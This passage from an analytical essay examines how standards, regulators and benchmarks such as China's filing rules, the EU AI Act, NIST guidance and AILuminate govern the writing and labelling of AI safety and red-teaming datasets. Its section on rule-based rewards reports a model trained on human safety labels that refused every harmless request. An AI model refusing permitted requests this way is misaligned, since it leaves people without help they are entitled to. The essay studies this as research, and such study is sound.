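The annotation standard and the services standard are both formally voluntary, and the online catalogue ChineseStandard.net lists them as "recommended". They gain force through filing, the process by which providers get permission to offer chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion. According to its introduction, the services standard supports this process.

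According to an undated guide from the city of Guangzhou, *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large Model Filing and Registration*, the provider assesses its own model and submits a safety report, its annotation rules, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies test accounts with and without its extra content filters. The provincial internet regulator examines the material and tests the model, then the national regulator conducts a second review, and either can turn the provider down.

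Officials can therefore read both the guideline and the test questions, which outsiders can rarely do elsewhere. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Another 955 applications using an already filed model had completed a simpler registration, which does not require a safety report under the Guangzhou guide.

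Filing does not show that a company follows its own rules. On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry warned that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety, as Cailian Press reported in *Generative AI Safety Needs Our Joint Protection* (2026). The bureau said that companies that only appear to comply most often have security equipment they do not use and rules they do not enforce. It added that if a company cannot show it has carried out a rule, that rule may count as evidence of poor management. CSET, which translated the services standard, also says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely.

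The public sees very little of this testing. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. The companies may have tested the others privately, and many of the releases came before the standards took effect. The filing system gives officials information that outside researchers cannot check.

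The Chinese state may soon write more of the tests itself. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities have begun building a safety benchmark. A common benchmark would stop providers from choosing easy questions, but someone working for the state would then have to choose the questions.

Data buyers could also spread the use of the annotation standard. The *Compliance Guide to Data Annotation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a draft from the industry association CECC, incorporates the standard by reference, and buyers can use the guide when deciding whether to accept a supplier's work.

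### Adversarial testing in the European Union and the United States

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't set the number of prompts or include instructions for writing them. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must describe their testing in technical documentation, which the European Commission can request.

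The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories can use question sets, red teaming and other methods, but some of their testing must be open-ended to find unexpected behaviour. They also commit to using qualified evaluators and, in most cases, independent external ones. A company could follow the code carefully and never test how its model answers an ordinary question about cannabis, because everyday drug crime is not among the four risks.

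Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let officials challenge weak testing after it has happened, whereas China's filing process requires approval before a service opens to the public.

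American federal guidance is voluntary. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), or AI 600-1, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists twelve risks and suggests about 200 actions to address them. One risk, "dangerous, violent, or hateful content", includes output that recommends illegal activities, so a drug prompt would fit there. Some of the other risks, such as environmental impacts, have little to do with what a prompt writer could test.

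NIST's advice on red teaming is mainly about who should do it. It describes teams of experts, members of the public, a mixture of both, and people working with AI. It recommends that team members have varied backgrounds and know the setting in which people will use the system. It also advises organisations to analyse the findings before acting on them, but it sets no quotas and provides no inspectors.

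In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the profile. His administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the broader framework that the profile supplements. A dataset maker who takes harm categories from an official list may therefore have to decide whether to keep a category after a change of government.

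### AILuminate as a case of central control

MLCommons has no legal power over developers, but it owns AILuminate and can decide what goes into it. AILuminate's twelve categories fall into three groups. Five concern physical harm, such as violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. Five concern other harms, such as hate, defamation and nonviolent crime, which covers drugs. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on the setting.

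MLCommons also set firm quotas, which add up to 24,000 prompts across the practice and official sets, or about 500 for each of its two imaginary users in each category of each set. Suppliers decided how to divide the categories further. Toloka used 375 subcategories, or about 31 per category, a much finer division than MLCommons or the Chinese government made.

The suppliers also did much of the reviewing, before MLCommons ran its own checks. Even if the volunteers who checked for realism had read only English prompts, they would have covered at most about 3% of the 24,000. By comparison, China's annotation standard requires a reviewer to approve every safety item, but doesn't require the reviewer to judge whether a prompt is realistic.

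MLCommons controlled how annotators judged responses much more closely than how people wrote prompts. It set rules for judging several kinds of doubtful cases, while prompt writers got their detailed instructions from the suppliers.

Developers have no say over the prompts in the official test, so they cannot write themselves an easy question bank, as a Chinese provider could. MLCommons keeps the prompts secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but this also prevents outsiders from counting how many concern drugs or how many are near-copies of one another.

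### Voluntary rules for data work

Other voluntary rules focus on the workers. In 2022, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, published guidelines for companies that buy data work. They recommend paying at least a local living wage, running a pilot before the main task, choosing suitable workers, giving them tested instructions and setting up regular communication with them. If a pilot showed that half the workers didn't know whether a worried parent counts as an adversary, the task designer could still change the instructions before the main task.

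*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, is a list of questions for dataset makers to answer publicly. The questions cover which parts of the task are subjective, what instructions the annotators received, how the makers checked that the instructions were clear, and who the annotators were. The answers would help a researcher work out whether annotators disagreed because a rule was unclear or because their values differed, but they would not help an annotator decide what to do during the task.

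There is little evidence about how many companies follow either document. DeepMind worked with Partnership on AI on a published account of adopting the guidelines, but one willing company is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Chalkidis found that disclosure has declined among large developers, which suggests that the kind of openness Díaz and colleagues proposed has become rarer since their proposal. Companies may still keep such records privately, or pay and instruct workers well without publishing anything.

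### How far each set of rules reaches

| Rules | Harm categories | Numbers | Instructions for writers or annotators | Checks on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's services standard | 31 types of risk | At least 2,000 test questions, with minimums per type | Training, exams and written rules for annotators | Review of every safety item, with test questions submitted at filing |
| China's annotation standard | The same 31 types | 200 items per type and a 3% safety share, both recommended | Rules with examples, and an arbitrator for disputes | One reviewer per item, and rejection of a batch if over 5% of safety items fail |
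| EU AI Act and code of practice | Four risks, named in the code | None for prompts | Requirements for evaluators' qualifications | Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| NIST profile | 12 risks | None | Advice on who should take part | None |
| AILuminate | 12 categories | 1,000 prompts per category in each set | Detailed rules for judging responses, with prompt guidelines left to suppliers | Supplier review and further checks by MLCommons |
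| Partnership on AI guidelines | None | A living wage, but no data quotas | Tested instructions and a way to communicate | None |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | None | None | Publication of the instructions used | Public documentation |

Only the Chinese standards and AILuminate combine categories with counts of prompts or questions, but they don't determine what an individual prompt contains. A writer under any of these rules could still choose the drug, the speaker and the country, and decide how to disguise the request. Even under the strictest quotas, fifty versions of one question would count as fifty questions unless a reviewer noticed the repetition.

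AILuminate's guidance, China's annotation standard and the leaked Surge file all give more detail on judging or writing responses than on coming up with prompts. This suits a company that wants consistent labels, but it leaves suppliers and individual writers to decide what the dataset covers.

Central control is strongest when someone above the prompt writer owns a finished list, such as a keyword library or a secret set of prompts. People who use the list have little discretion because its compilers have already made the choices. For AILuminate, those compilers mostly worked at the suppliers.

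Inspection is also difficult. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) includes translating policy goals into technical requirements and verifying training data among the problems that researchers have yet to solve. An inspector can count questions and read exam records, but cannot easily confirm that a company trained its model on the dataset it submitted.

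China's annotation standard requires organisations to log every correction to an annotation, including both versions, the names of the annotator and the corrector, and the times. Together with the arbitrators' decisions, these logs would be valuable for studying judgement calls because they could show how often reviewers overrule annotators and on which subjects. The standard does not require companies to publish them.

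## Why written rules leave choices open, and what narrows them

None of the rulebooks compared so far settles what an individual prompt contains. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see a limit of centralised governance in gaps like this, but they don't set out an argument for it. A plausible version has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules and guidelines are general. They describe kinds of prompts and responses.
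2. A safety dataset consists of particular prompts.
3. No guideline settles every detail of every prompt.
4. Whoever settles the remaining details affects what the dataset tests or teaches.
5. Therefore, the people who set the rules do not fully determine the dataset.

Guidelines are usually general, but a company could instead write every prompt itself and leave nothing to a supplier. Its own employees would then make the choices, so the argument applies wherever one group writes rules and another writes prompts, even inside a single company.

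A guideline can allow far more prompts than a dataset can include. Suppose a guideline on drugs lists 10 drugs, 8 kinds of speaker, 6 purposes, 5 disguises and 4 countries. That makes 9,600 combinations, each of which can be worded in different ways. A dataset with 167 drug prompts, an even share of AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category, can include at most 1.7% of the combinations. The organiser can have software pick combinations at random, much as STAR did with its templates, but people still have to draw up the lists and write the prompts.

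### Why no guideline settles every prompt

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why rules leave some cases undecided in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Roller skates and an electric toy car are like a car in some ways and unlike it in others, so somebody has to decide whether they are similar enough. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". Definitions reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also use general words.

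Hart gave two reasons why even a perfect language would not solve the problem: people who write rules can't foresee every situation, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but never weighed quiet against a child's fun with a toy car. Similarly, someone who writes "do not help with illegal drug use" may never have thought about a parent who finds tablets in a teenager's bedroom.

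Some choices are easier to settle in advance. Hart observed that when it comes to which side of the road to drive on, having a clear rule matters much more than which rule it is. The choice of jurisdiction for the cannabis prompts is largely of this kind. A rule also works well when one fact nearly always outweighs the others, as with killing, where the exceptions are few and easy to describe. Warnings about drugs are harder to settle this way, because the right answer depends on who is asking, what they have taken and what they will do with the information.

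Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording settles even the cases that seem plain. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a working truck that serves as a memorial in the park. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the ban on vehicles covered this one without asking what the ban was for. Safety tests contain similar cases. "How can I kill a Python process?", from the XSTest set of harmless prompts, contains an alarming verb but is about stopping a computer program. A guideline that states the purpose of each category would help people with such cases more than a longer list of forbidden words.

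Ronald Dworkin, another critic of Hart, held that principles still bind judges when the rules run out. Buyl and colleagues explain that a rule either applies or doesn't, while a principle has what Dworkin called a "dimension of weight", so people have to weigh it against other principles. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Dworkin also distinguished two kinds of discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol must use judgement, and can judge wrongly. If he is ordered to take any five men, no choice is wrong. A writer asked for the most realistic drug prompts has the first kind of discretion, while the crowd workers Anthropic invited to make up their own topics had something much closer to the second.

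In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of how people use machines, Suchman (1985) compared a plan to a map. Many cognitive scientists of the time instead treated a plan as something that prescribes action in as much detail as necessary. A mapmaker can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will be able to see it, and the writer of an instruction relies on the reader's surroundings in the same way. A prompt writer's surroundings include the model's last reply, which may call for a follow-up question that no guideline listed. Suchman's point applies to all instructions, good and bad, so it doesn't justify one that is too sketchy to use.

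### When individual choices matter

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policies they carry out. For example, police officers partly set their department's policy on minor offences when they choose which ones to overlook.

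One of Lipsky's cases shows how people can get around a clear rule. American veterans' hospitals could treat only those outpatients who would soon be admitted. Doctors apparently used this exception for patients they did not expect to admit. When a new programme allowed outpatient care, the number of people treated under the exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the programme. The rule conflicted with the doctors' view of good treatment, and the exception let them act on that view. Similarly, a prompt writer who thinks a quota is pointless could fill it with rewordings of a single question.

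Lipsky also warned that rules can make supervision harder when they are so numerous and contradictory that staff can apply only some of them. An 83-page guideline like Surge's could have this effect, though nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

Writers' individual choices matter less when they cancel out. If 200 people each write a few drug prompts and choose the speakers on a whim, the dataset will probably contain a reasonable mixture of students, nurses and parents. The choices matter more when a few people write most of the prompts, as in Anthropic's red-team data, or when many writers share a habit. Many real datasets are therefore affected by who settles the details, though this matters little if the model gives much the same answer whoever is speaking.

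### Determining a dataset and governing it

The argument does show that written rules leave choices open, but rules can still govern what people do. A speed limit lets drivers choose where they go, when they set out and how far below the limit they drive, but it still restricts their speed. Hart criticised sceptics who concluded from the gaps in rules that judges were not bound by any. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he wrote. Lipsky accepted that senior officials set the main dimensions of policy, such as who is eligible for a benefit and how much they get.

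*Street-Level Bureaucracy* may understate the influence of people higher up. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* criticises Lipsky for neglecting managers, who have considerable discretion and affect how much discretion their staff have. Their equivalents in safety work are task designers and managers at vendors. If a vendor's manager decides that all drug prompts should be about cannabis, the lack of prompts about other drugs is not evidence of the prompt writers' discretion.

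To show that a centre cannot govern a dataset, critics would need evidence that it cannot notice and correct the choices that matter to it. MLCommons runs its own checks on suppliers' prompts, and Chinese regulators can reject a provider's filing. Neither can easily spot situations that nobody thought of, but a better audit could find some. A centre cannot determine every prompt, even in principle, but where it fails to govern them, the causes are often practical, such as missing records, secrecy or low pay.

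Hart discussed two of the ways the law governs conduct that no rule can describe in advance. A legislature can require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and let a specialist body work out what that means after studying the industry. It can also require everyone to take reasonable care, leave them to judge what is reasonable, and have courts correct them afterwards. MLCommons used the first method when it left suppliers to write the detailed guidelines, and the second when reviewers rejected drafts.

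### Judges give reasons and prompt writers rarely do

The comparison with law has limits. Judges usually explain their decisions, follow earlier ones and can be overruled on appeal. A prompt writer normally doesn't explain why a prompt is about heroin rather than cannabis, and may never see what other writers decided in similar cases.

Buyl and colleagues, who also compare annotators to judges, point to a difference of scale. A judge makes a few weighty decisions, while annotators make many small ones that nobody examines individually. Precedents also develop slowly enough for courts to correct a bad one, whereas a model can repeat what it learned from annotators in millions of conversations as soon as it is released.

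Lipsky's officials are a closer match in some ways, but someone refused a benefit knows about it and may complain, whereas nobody complains about a prompt that was never written. Lipsky also described his officials as having far more discretion than junior workers in most organisations, and unions or civil service rules protected some of them. A contractor paid by the task may be free to choose a prompt's content but have almost no power to question a rejection.

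The theories therefore support the claim that rules leave choices open, but not the claim that prompt writers are as accountable for their choices as judges or officials are.

### Discretion as a fault and as a resource

Buyl and colleagues think current alignment work allows too much discretion. They fear that annotators will use it arbitrarily and that nobody will be able to tell which values a model has learned. They also warn of "alignment-washing", in which a company appears to follow ethical principles while unexamined choices determine what those principles mean. Discretion also makes coverage uneven, because writers left to themselves tend to write about what they know.

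*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), a version of the essay cited earlier on red teamers' training, also raises concerns about hidden values, but focuses mainly on companies. Social media platforms at first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful posts, under a rule that amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". These employees often underestimated the harm to women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and sexual and gender minorities. AI companies have since developed their own lists of harms, largely in private, and rarely explain how they choose what to include.

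If Gillespie and colleagues are right, tighter guidelines replace the hidden values of many prompt writers with those of the few employees who write the guidelines. The essay reports no new data, and its comparison with social media can't establish that AI companies are making the same mistakes. But it shows why consistency alone is a poor test of a guideline.

Others consider discretion useful. Zacka, in *When the State Meets the Street*, argues that public policy works only if front-line staff can interpret vague directives and find compromises between competing values. Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping people in red teaming out of a similar respect for human judgement. Feffer and colleagues add a reason specific to testing: an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that nobody was instructed to look for. A prompt writer who is free to go beyond the instructions may find one of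 these harms.

Giving red-teamers freedom doesn't guarantee that they will find unexpected harms, as the lack of attacks involving code in Anthropic's data shows. An organiser who wants to find such harms has to recruit people who know different things and pay them for time spent on ideas that fail.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because labels need to be consistent and prompts need to be varied. It therefore makes sense to set fairly tight rules for labels and looser ones for prompts, and to check what the prompts cover. Somebody still has to decide whose view of harm to enforce through the labelling rules.

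### Quotas, reviewers and arbitrators

A quota controls only what the organiser counts. STAR assigned target groups to its red teamers, and the attacks were spread fairly evenly over most of those groups. A quota for drug prompts would stop writers from ignoring drugs, but it would not stop them from making every speaker a student. Organisers can check for this kind of repetition by counting speakers, purposes and near-copies after the first few hundred prompts, while there is still time to change the instructions. They can also cap each person's share of the prompts. A 1% cap guarantees at least 100 writers.

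A second reviewer catches some of the first one's mistakes. If each misses 30% of unsuitable drafts, and they make their mistakes independently, 9% get past both. The benefit shrinks if the reviewers had the same training and overlook the same things. Reviewing individual drafts also doesn't show which prompts are missing, so someone needs to review the dataset as a whole.

China's annotation standard requires an arbitrator to settle disagreements. Hart compared final authority in law to an official scorer in a game. The scorer's word is final, but a scoring rule still exists and the scorer can misapply it. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". An arbitrator who gives no reasons makes it hard for workers to tell whether the decision follows a rule or only the arbitrator's preference. The record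 of decisions that the Chinese standard requires would help much more if annotators could read it and it explained each decision.

### Banks of decided cases

Organisers could turn such records into a collection of past decisions for people to consult. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) tested this approach with five groups on two kinds of decision. Consulting earlier decisions made people's judgements significantly more accurate for four of the five groups, with gains of 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Language models gained 20.8 to 32.9 points. Showing more past cases and treating them as binding both helped.

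This is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies discussed here, but it is about judging rather than writing prompts. A case bank also can't contain an answer to every new case. Hart described a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch how to behave. The boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. Similarly, if one parent's question about tablets is accepted, it is unclear whether the parent, the tablets or the polite tone made the difference. A sentence of explanation with each case would remove much of this doubt.

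A team at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, has proposed building such collections deliberately. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the team asked experts which features of a case matter and had a language model vary those features in the original cases. For the drug rule, the model could change the user's age, the drug or the stated reason one at a time, and people could decide each version. This approach is attractive because people may agree on particular cases even when they can't agree on a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* favours the idea, but its writer later began working with the team, so its assessment is not fully independent. The team's own paper, *Case Repositories* (2023), presents the collections as an addition to written principles and describes the work as an early attempt.

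Case banks are riskier for prompt writers than for annotators, because writers tend to imitate examples. Annotators should be consistent with earlier decisions, but a writer who copies an accepted prompt adds little to a dataset. It would be safer to show writers pairs of accepted and rejected drafts on several subjects, with reasons, and tell them not to reuse the situations.

### Someone to ask

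Suchman gives a reason to let workers ask questions. She describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked someone they believed was a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them. When two answers contradicted each other, they assumed the counsellor had changed his mind or had a deeper purpose.

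A prompt writer who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" may infer a rule even if the reviewers are inconsistent. The writer might conclude, for example, that prompts about nurses always fail, and act on that belief for weeks without anyone else knowing.

Suchman argued that people in conversation constantly notice and repair misunderstandings, which is impossible with a fixed text. The natural remedy is a named person who answers workers' questions quickly and shares the answers with everyone. The contact who advised Gray Swan's testers on risky actions did part of this job. The evidence that such a person would improve a safety dataset is indirect, but the task designer would at least learn from the questions where the guideline is unclear. Few workers would ask unless organisers paid them for the time it took.

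### Opening the guidelines to others

Publishing the instructions, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, lets outsiders see how much discretion writers had and point out what the instructions omitted, but it doesn't reduce that discretion.

People affected by a harm can also help write the guideline. Their knowledge is most useful before the categories are fixed, when they can still add a harm the organisers have missed. STAR's comparison of targeted groups with outsiders doesn't test this, because its organisers had already chosen the groups and the kinds of harm.

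Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own mistreatment can become exploitative. Paying them and letting them decline would reduce that danger. The organiser also has to give participants some influence over the final text, since consultation makes little difference if employees can ignore everything participants say.

### Replacing annotators with written rules

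Automation is the most ambitious remedy, since it takes many of the small decisions away from people. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method from OpenAI, intended to avoid the personal biases that annotators fall back on when instructions are vague. In one experiment, annotators ranked responses to users who mentioned self-harm, and some preferred those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline. Their choices were kind and reasonable, but a model trained on them could have learned to give that number to people in other regions, where it would be no use.

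The method breaks a policy into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The training program then calculates

total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ,

where each *φ* is mostly one of these probabilities and each *w* is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that responses would rank in the order the policy required. For a request the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal had to score above a preachy one, and a preachy one above a response that complied.

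For comparison, the researchers trained another model on labels from people who knew the policy and had done similar work for months. These annotators had detailed instructions, but the first model trained on their labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The data contained too few examples in which a refusal of a harmless request got a low score. The problem lay in the mix of examples, so checking the labels one by one might not have revealed it. The researchers corrected the data and compared three models:

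| Training data | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a better balance, though the human labels produced the safest model. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. They applied their own policy, so the figures measure how well each model followed that policy, not whether the policy was good.

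People still made many of the decisions. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on what counted as unsafe and how the model should respond, and did not study how to design such policies. The researchers chose the statements that the grading model judged, and labelled 518 responses by hand to tune its instructions. They also set the ratio between requests to refuse and requests to answer, which affected how cautious the trained model became. Their choice of grading model also mattered, since the largest judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

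### Generating data from principles

Other methods leave more to the model. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model revise and compare responses according to written principles. Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model a great deal of discretion about what harm is. Buyl and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's account, the model used one principle at a time rather than all of them for every response. If it picks from 20 principles with equal probability and four are about racism, racism will guide a fifth of the comparisons, whether or not whoever wrote the list meant to give it that priority.

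*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a more selective method. It trains a model, the Rule Adapter, to pick the most important of 100 safety rules for each prompt and pair of responses. Scores on the chosen rules determine which response is labelled safer, and these labels are used to train a reward model. The Rule Adapter favours rules on which the two responses differ most. This is sensible for teaching a model to tell responses apart, but the largest difference may be on a minor matter. For example, one response might be much ruder than another but only slightly more dangerous. The researchers who designed the Rule Adapter decided how to handle such cases, and it applies their decision to responses they have never seen.

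Work on leading models now includes generating training data from written rules, as with Anthropic's filter for biology questions. Updating a rule and generating new data is quicker than hiring and retraining annotators, but an error in the rule can spread through the whole dataset before anyone notices.

Models that write adversarial prompts also have limits. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, the attacking model produced refusals when its reasoning mode was on, so the researchers turned that mode off. A dataset maker who did not check for refusals could leave gaps where the writing model's safety training was strongest, much as people leave gaps when they avoid upsetting subjects. Automation also did not spare people from the material, because the researchers had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to check the results.

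Gillespie and colleagues doubt that full automation is possible, because people keep changing their minds about what is harmful. Models have improved greatly since that paper was written, and a capable one may now apply a clear rule more consistently than a tired annotator. But greater ability doesn't settle whose idea of harm the rule should express. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, announced a workshop on combining human expertise with automated testing. Its proposals include shared libraries of scenarios and ways to check automated tests against experts' judgement.

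Automation therefore moves discretion to the people who write the instructions and choose the model, and to the model itself, whose priorities can differ from those of human annotators. It also concentrates discretion. When several hundred people write prompts, their odd assumptions may partly cancel out, but an odd assumption in a single instruction can affect every prompt. But an auditor with access to the written instruction can change a sentence and generate the data again to see what difference it made, which is impossible with a crowd worker's passing thoughts.
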